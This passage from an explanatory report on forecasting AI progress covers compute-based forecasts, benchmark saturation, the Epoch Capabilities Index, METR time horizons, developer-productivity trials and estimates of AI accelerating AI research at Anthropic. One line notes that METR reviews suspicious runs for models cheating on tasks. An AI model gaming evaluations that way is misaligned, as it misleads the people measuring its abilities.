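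Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that Cotra's whole report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, since enough doublings will eventually meet any requirement. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out a date from them is still useful. Nostalgebraist also said in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent time on the wrong things. Alexander agrees that the forecast failed because of how it handled algorithmic progress.

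Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the most practical criticism two years after the report. He argued that Cotra's model was too certain about its dates because it used single values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices, instead of ranges that change over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecasts. Epoch AI's current range for efficiency growth, 2 to 50-fold a year, shows how much uncertainty a single value can leave out. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Crox's comparison, a millionfold increase in effective compute would take seven years at the low end of that range and less than three at the high end.

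## Benchmark scores, capability indices and task length

Forecasters who extrapolate test results don't have to guess how much compute is enough, because the results measure what models can already do. If insurers would accept a system that passes a certain test, a forecaster can record each new model's score on it and extend the trend to the passing mark. The hard part is choosing the units, because percentage scores can't rise above 100 and it is often unclear how much improvement a given increase represents on the scales that replace them.

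### Why a single score can't be extended

Suppose the best models get 5%, 18%, 50% and 82% of the decisions right on a test of insurance claims in four consecutive years. Extending the latest gain of 32 points gives 114% for the fifth year. Yet the models behind these invented scores improve by the same amount every year. If x is a model's ability minus the difficulty of the test, the score follows a logistic curve:

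score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In the example, x rises from −3 to −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Its next value is 3, which gives 95%.

Near the floor of the curve, models can improve a lot while the score barely moves, because nearly every question is still too hard. In the steep middle, the same improvement adds 32 points. Near the ceiling, the curve flattens again and the benchmark saturates. Lewis (2026) warns in *General capability* that a score of zero seldom means a model has no ability, and that slow gains near 100% aren't evidence that AI progress is slowing.

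Forecasters can avoid the impossible 114% by converting scores to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), which recovers x. In the example, x grows by 1.5 a year, so the score reaches 99% about a year after it reaches 95%, and 99.9% a year and a half after that. But the conversion magnifies noise near the ceiling. On a test with 100 questions, 97% and 99% differ by only two questions, which in log-odds equals nine months of progress.

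If an insurer's staff decide 98% of claims correctly, a system has to score at least 98% to replace them. Scores that high are near the test's ceiling, where it is worst at telling models apart. Lewis gives an autopilot as an example of a task where only the last fraction of a percent counts. For scientific breakthroughs, by contrast, even a low success rate could be valuable.

### Combining benchmarks into an index

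The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around saturation by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through the models that have taken both. It assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. Epoch AI has scores for roughly 200 models on 50 benchmarks, with many gaps, and a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them.

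The resulting scale has no ceiling, so a forecaster can extend a trend on it, but it also has no natural zero or unit. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score on the index went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. A score of 150 therefore does not mean that a model is 50% more capable than one scoring 100.

The index has risen 14 points a year only since September 2024. Before reasoning models arrived, it rose roughly five to seven points a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how much steeper the trend became. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from September 2024 at six points a year would have expected a gain of 12 points in two years, but the actual gain was about 28.

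A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee reports separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics with 170, but it scores 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. The model that leads overall may therefore not be the best one to track when forecasting a particular kind of work.

The choice of models can affect the trend as much as the choice of benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed rests partly on Anthropic's own capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are also consistent with Mythos being a single jump and the underlying pace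 staying the same. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain, but most outside forecasters have data only on the public ones.

### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of human work instead of index points. The version METR introduced in January 2026 uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from actions that take seconds to projects of up to 30 hours, and a program scores nearly all of them.

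To find out how long each task takes people, METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, typically with four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one, two and four hours count as two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

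Next, each AI model attempts every task, usually six times, with tools and a limit on time and text. METR has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are constants for that model. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so log₂ t = a / b. If a is 4.2 and b is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, which gives log₂ t = 4.7 and a horizon of 26 minutes. METR plots the logarithm of the 50% horizon against release date for the record-setting models, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

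Since a and b determine both horizons, the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) has acknowledged that doing better on tasks it usually fails can lower a model's 80% horizon. Lewis describes an even stranger case, in which changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

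The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a capable newcomer, such as a contractor who has never seen the project. On tasks taken from the upkeep of METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors it hired. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task, and running a model again on a task it failed often won't help.

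When measuring task length, METR counts only work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour problems therefore count as a one-hour task, and a year's backlog of insurance claims counts as a short task because each claim can be handled separately.

### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and re-estimated the trend over several periods.

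| Period fitted | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (interval 129–211) | 131 days (interval 107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The seven-month and four-month figures mostly describe different periods, though forecasters often quote them as if one had replaced the other. METR's revised tasks left the estimated rate since 2019 unchanged, but they account for part of the difference since 2023. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the revised tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. They include 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people had been timed on only five of the 31.

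Some models soon reached the limit of what these tasks could measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, which is why METR warned in May 2026 about estimates above 16 hours. In June, METR could not produce a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

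Time horizons therefore saturate like other benchmark scores. Lewis calculates that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of the total score on METR's tasks, so a model that solves 70% of them can double its horizon only about five more times before it solves them all. Small errors also matter more near the limit. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

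Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgment, where models are weaker. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports a new doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the human times are now estimates, so METR has extended the measure's range but lost much of its original appeal, which was that people had been timed doing the tasks.

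### Extending the line to a work week

In January 2026 the model with the longest horizon was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times as long. To reach that length, the horizon has to double 2.9 times (log₂ 7.5), and the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | Date for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
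| 7 months (since 2019) | 20 months | Mid-2027 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 12.5 months | December 2026 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 10.5 months | October 2026 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 8.5 months | August 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra's result means that models had reached 40 hours by 20 November 2026 at the latest, at least eight months before the date given by the slowest line. The 3.6-month rate looks most accurate, but METR estimated it from data that already included late-2026 models, so the result hardly tests it. The two faster rates from January are a fairer test because a forecaster could have used them in advance. One gives a date earlier than the result, and the other gives a later one. A forecaster in January had good reason to prefer the recent trend, but could not have known which recent starting year would give the best forecast.

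The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the low end gives April 2027 and the high end July 2026, so this one measurement can move the date by nine months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, shows a sensible way to publish such a forecast. It fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, excludes models above 16 hours, and extends both lines to a workday, week, month and year. It repeats the fit 10,000 times with different random samples of the models to get a range of dates. It also states that this range does not include the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, which readers would otherwise probably assume it covers.

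Even a forecast that allowed for faster growth proved too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case the recent acceleration was real. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) no longer finds it plausible that AI will struggle with 24-hour tasks in December.

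Cotra's new guess in March was more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure of one work week is at the upper edge of the January range but well short of 100 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, another six weeks would add only about 13 hours. In January, Cotra put too much weight on the long-run rate, and in March probably too much on a single large jump. The comparison is rough because METR's later tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind.

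A related forecast missed by more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures horizons on problems that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes before the end of 2026, though it nearly saturated their tasks, and they can't rule out a horizon as short as eight minutes or as long as an hour.

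### How well the horizons hold up

The most obvious objection is that METR treats human completion times as exact, even when they come from a few attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

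The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves a forecast date by about four months at the recent rate and eight at the old one. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and true growth faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

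The shape of METR's curve is also questionable because it assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and recomputed the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks. To compare the methods, they fitted each to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the rest. The spline did better on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the range where human time is a poor predictor of difficulty.

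For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so this criticism barely changes the estimate for a model like Opus 4.6. It matters more for a growth rate measured from 2023, because GPT-4 and its contemporaries are at the start of that line. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, but they warn that the relation between time and difficulty may not stay steady beyond the present range. The step from week-long to month-long tasks could be unusually easy or hard.

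Supporters of the trend often answer such objections by pointing to other data. The January 2026 results offer less support than they seem to. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the old and new task sets share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other domains, including self-driving, computer use and science questions, and found broadly similar growth, though each result was noisy. A critic replied in *Transformer* that these tests have the same faults as METR's, because many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic, and developers train their models for them.

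The reply weakens the case for a universal growth rate, but it doesn't explain away the gains on METR's own tasks. Differences in horizon length are a bigger problem for forecasters outside software, because METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In some domains, the time a task takes a human may not be a useful measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this measure predicted success poorly on video understanding, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

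### A straight line and an exponential

Epoch AI's chart shows capability rising in a straight line with one bend, while METR's shows it curving steeply upwards. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that ten points on Epoch AI's index, or ten extra hours of task length on METR's chart, are the same amount of improvement everywhere.

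The intervals on the index depend on Epoch AI's assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve. This is a convention, and other curves can fit the scores equally well. Moving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability because of that choice, much as IQ scores follow a bell curve because the tests' designers decided they should.

METR's hours come from real people, but Lewis suspects that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. A child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables might need a minute for a sum that an adult does in a second, without being sixty times worse at mathematics. Research on human test-taking supports this. Completion times usually spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a more able person needs a roughly constant fraction of the time a less able person takes. If so, a steady gain in ability produces an exponential gain in hours.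 METR's data fit this account. The share of tasks that models solve has risen in two straight segments, and the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost in step with it. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each model's ability, which don't use hours as the unit, also match METR's logarithmic chart almost perfectly after rescaling.

Lewis's best example is the jump from Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes after METR's corrections, to Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

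Task length doubles every 3.6 months, or about 3.3 times a year, while the index rises 14 points a year, so one doubling corresponds to about four index points. This conversion is rough because the two rates cover different periods and tasks.

This objection is less damaging to forecasts than it sounds, because the predicted date when a model first completes 40-hour tasks is the same whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or index points, as long as the forecaster converts the trend line along with the axis. The objection does undermine claims about how much better models have become, including the popular inference that AI progress must be explosive because it looks explosive on a chart in hours.

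It also casts doubt on the acceleration of 2024. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly very short actions, and the rest are mostly longer projects. Longer tasks separate models more sharply because they require many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task 8% of the time, and at 97% it completes 22%. On a two-step task, the same improvement raises success only from 90% to 94%. The trend bends upwards around when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Epoch AI's index bends at a similar date, when many new reasoning benchmarks appeared that separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Both bends could therefore come from the tests rather than from faster progress in the models.

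Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and reasoning models arrived at the same time, so a real acceleration would look much the same. Later results still favour using the recent rate. A forecaster who dismissed the bend as an artefact and kept to the seven-month line would have predicted the 40-hour mark most of a year too late. But if the slope depends partly on how sharply the tasks separate models, it may change again whenever METR changes its tasks.

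### Longer tasks and slower compute

If task horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow from a work week in November 2026 to a work month (167 hours) around July 2027 and a work year (2,000 hours) around July 2028. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, which ties horizon growth to compute growth, put month-long tasks much later, in 2029, or in 2033 with slower spending.

The 2029 date already looks too late because it assumed that task horizons double every seven months. A slowdown would also cause a shorter delay. If compute growth halved now and horizon growth halved with it, horizons would double every 7.2 months and month-long tasks would arrive in early 2028, a delay of about seven months instead of four years. In their scenario, spending slows only after about 2028, by which time horizons would already exceed a work year on the recent trend.

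Their link between compute and horizons may not be fixed. The doubling time for horizons is now about half what it was in the period they studied, but compute growth has not sped up to match. One likely reason is that developers moved a rising share of their compute into reinforcement learning, a shift they can make only once. *METR Time Horizons*, written when METR released its January 2026 estimates, predicted on these grounds that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. There was no sign of this slowdown by November 2026. The reasoning still holds for 2027, so July 2027 is an early date for month-long tasks.

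The meaning of a month-long or year-long horizon is also uncertain. Cotra observes that one person has to debug a failing program from start to finish, while a team can divide a month-long project into parts. Almost no year-long task is indivisible, except perhaps a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture. If AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could manage larger projects by splitting them up and assigning the pieces, and the horizon would stop being a limit. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. On that measure, a year of one person's work might count as a few weeks, so a forecast for "year-long tasks" has to specify whether it means one person's time or a team's.

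## How far test results translate into useful work

A forecaster may know when a model will pass the claims test and still not know how much work it will save an insurer. Suppose that a handler settles a claim in 30 minutes without help. The model drafts a decision almost at once, the handler checks the draft in 10 minutes, and 80% of the drafts are good enough to use. The handler redoes the rest from scratch, so the average claim takes 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes, and the handler works 1.9 times as fast as before. If the check takes 25 minutes because the handler has to reread the whole file, the average rises to 31 minutes and the model slows the work down. (All these figures are invented.) The general formula is

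speed-up = T / (c + (1 − p) × T)

where T is the time the work takes without AI, c is the time needed to check the model's output, and p is the probability that the output is good enough. AI saves time only if c is smaller than p × T.

Test scores estimate how often a model is right, but not how long people spend checking its work. Suppose an insurance claim takes a handler 30 minutes by hand. If the model's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and each check still takes 10 minutes, the handler works 2.6 times as fast as without the model. If the insurer then trusts the model enough to check only one claim in ten, staff time falls to just over a minute per claim, though about 4.5% of claims go out with a wrong decision that nobody has checked. The productivity gain can therefore stay modest while scores climb, then jump when people stop checking most of the work.

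The value of p is also likely to be lower at work than on a test. A test supplies a complete file, but real customers forget papers and ring up with corrections. An experienced handler may also know which garage inflates its bills. Such background knowledge makes a large difference in software too, as METR found when its engineers worked ten times as fast as its contractors. Even a perfect decision doesn't change the rest of the job, such as waiting for a surveyor to visit the house.

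### Code changes that pass the tests and fail the review

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured part of the gap between test results and useful work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and automatic tests decide whether the change works. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%.

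Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some ignored the project's style and standards, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. A score of 60% therefore suggests that a model working alone would produce acceptable fixes for closer to 30% of such problems. But the models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate for current models may be quite different.

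Automatic scoring can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a project's tests often check for one particular solution, and that the problem descriptions come from long conversations between people who knew the code. A model can therefore fail because it solved the problem in another way. METR checked 27 problems in its sample for such errors and found only one affected.

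For extrapolation, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. The approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference mostly disappeared when METR looked only at record-setting models. Naam also found that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. Both pieces of evidence are weak, but they count against the assumption that real work lags behind the tests by a fixed factor. A careful forecast should include a version in which the lag gets longer.

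### Work without an answer key

Reinforcement learning has improved models most where a program can check the answer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents inside AI companies completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at work requiring strategic judgment.

The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues published in November support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The first result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals the same researchers find useful, since that may also be low. Still, designing evaluations is real work for METR, and the models that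 failed at it can complete week-long programming tasks.

AI's usefulness may depend on how easily its work can be checked, not only on how clearly the task is specified. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Developers can test code by running it, even when the request was vague, while a proposed evaluation may look fine until an expert tries to use it. Insurance claims fall in between, because an insurer can check a payment against the policy but may never know whether a customer's story is credible.

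Some researchers build tests from work that people have been paid to do. In OpenAI's GDPval, released in autumn 2025, professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which, on tasks from 44 occupations. In the Remote Labor Index, released that same autumn by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, agents attempt whole freelance projects, and graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the expert in nearly half of the comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects. The tests used different tasks and graders, but much of the gap probably comes from the size of the job. GDPval supplies the files and specifies what to produce, so it leaves out much of what makes a project hard.

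Those scores are now out of date. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists completing entire remote-work projects unassisted among the things AI can now do. But completing some projects doesn't show how often a model succeeds, and none of the six models that Hong tested on Epoch AI's office work met the standard for an employee. For a forecast about claims handling, the share of whole files that a model closes acceptably is a better measure than its score on separate decisions.

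### Timing developers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. In the first half of 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned for their own projects, then randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Across 246 tasks by 16 developers, the work took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

This surprised many people because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but the maintainers' reviews help explain it. If only half of those solutions were acceptable, p was between 20% and 26%, and a developer who spent more than about a quarter of the normal time on prompting and checking would lose time overall. These developers also knew their code well, so they worked fast without help.

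METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither group's result rules out zero effect.

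The larger problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. Many refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

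A trial can understate AI's speed-up if developers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks on which it saves 90%. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 42 with AI, a speed-up of 1.9. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial measures 40 hours against 38, a speed-up of 1.05. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for this reason, though it adds that the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

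*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the developers and tasks missing from the data. The overall speed-up in the data was about 6%, ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Filling in the missing developers and tasks with values chosen to favour AI raised the overall figure to about 20%. This is a useful sensitivity check for late 2025, but it can't recover tasks that nobody submitted. Developers also increasingly ran several agents at once, which made the hours spent on any one task hard to define. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

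Surveys are cheaper, but their results can be unreliable. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and in value, because the two can differ widely. Someone who uses AI to build a tool in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but has gained little if the tool wasn't worth ten hours of work. METR warns that people find such questions difficult to answer accurately. That month, METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and concluded that its small sample and its framing made it weak evidence.

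Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter definition of productivity uplift. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic valued giving its technical staff AI as much as having them do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour without it. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having so large an effect. Many people who claim large productivity gains would probably give lower estimates if they had to use this definition.

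### Why AI companies' figures disagree

AI developers use AI more heavily than almost anyone, and the figures on how much it helps them seem to conflict. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was only about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

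The 90% figure describes who writes the code, so it could reach 100% without saving any time if people spent as long writing instructions and checking the code as they used to spend typing. At Google DeepMind, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Code per engineer measures output, but poorly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026 and called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Once code takes little effort to write, engineers will also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before.

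More fundamentally, the weak links that limit an insurer also limit an AI company, because faster coding can't speed up the rest of the work. If AI makes a share s of the work g times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s / g)

A research project might involve 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 hours instead of 100, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

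| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 10 times as fast | If it becomes 45 times as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 3.08 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

Coding's share of the work that holds back progress matters much more than how fast agents code, so two companies with equally good coding agents can progress at very different rates. If coding makes up a tenth of that work, the gain is about 10%, which would be easy to miss in a noisy capability index. This may help explain why Google DeepMind's internal index had kept rising at a steady rate. But in an interview published in late November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

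The 26% figure fits as well. If Claude did that share of the work with no staff time, and the other 74% went no faster, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. Some help with the remaining work could bring the speed-up close to METR's estimate.

This calculation assumes that extra code is worthless unless everything else keeps up. In July, METR (2026) published a calculation by its researcher Thomas Kwa that relaxes the assumption. Researchers who can code faster spend their time differently, for instance by running ten cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about one. The uplift U and the increase in code output M are then

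U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ measures how easily more code can replace other work. When σ is 1, the formulas simplify to M = g and U = M^β. With the eightfold increase in code and β = 0.5, the uplift is then √8, or about 2.8. The uplift depends much more on β than on σ. It falls to about 1.7 if β is 0.25, but barely changes, to 2.7 or 2.9, if σ is 0.5 or 2.

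Kwa concluded that uplift at Anthropic was plausibly above 2, though others at METR disagreed. M is the weakest part of the estimate. If other work were a strict bottleneck and coding took half of the time, useful code output could at most double, so most of an eightfold increase in code would have to be of little value. In a reply to Kwa, a reader described such a case, in which a team can test more product ideas than before but still finds good ones about as often. Putting the 45-fold increase into the same formula gives an uplift of 6.7, which is hard to reconcile with a doubled pace of progress unless most of the new code adds little or something else, such as compute for experiments, limits progress.

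### How firm the doubling is

METR's assessment looks at the models Anthropic produced rather than lines of code, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

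METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so the remaining possible causes are better methods, more staff and AI itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that's right, AI contributed a factor of about 1.8. The index covers only well-specified tasks, on which models have improved the most. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it soon might.

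Small differences in such estimates can have practical consequences. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, which applies if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already done so. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so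 the data can't show whether the factor is above or below 2.

### Extrapolating uplift

Uplift is closer to economic effects than any test score, because it includes the time people spend on checking and on work that AI can't do. It also affects the other trends. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become ninefold. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, the thousandfold increase for the claims model would take 1.8 years instead of 2.6, arriving in autumn 2028 instead of mid-2029. Adding this full effect to an extrapolation of recent test results would count some of it twice, because AI already helped build the models that were tested.

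There is too little data to fit a trend line. METR's two trials come closest to a series. Developers in the first trial worked 0.84 times as fast with AI as without it, and those who returned for the second worked 1.22 times as fast, an increase of about 45% within a year. Taking opposite ends of the two confidence intervals puts the change anywhere from a 6% fall to more than a doubling. The next estimate, METR's doubling at Anthropic, is for the progress of a whole company, so it doesn't belong on the same line.

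The share of work that AI leads may be a better series to follow, because it comes closest to s in the bottleneck formula. The last column of the table implies that steady growth in this share would produce accelerating growth in uplift. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but METR's conclusion rests partly on redacted evidence. The public series so far has two readings six months apart, both based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

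None of these figures applies to insurance. Claims handlers don't write code, and few insurers will rebuild their procedures around AI as quickly as an AI company does. An insurer could measure its own uplift by giving handlers AI for a random half of their claims and timing each claim from start to finish, including any corrections and complaints. It would have to start before handlers come to rely on AI, because METR's experience suggests that they may refuse to work without it after that.

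## Adoption rates and revenue

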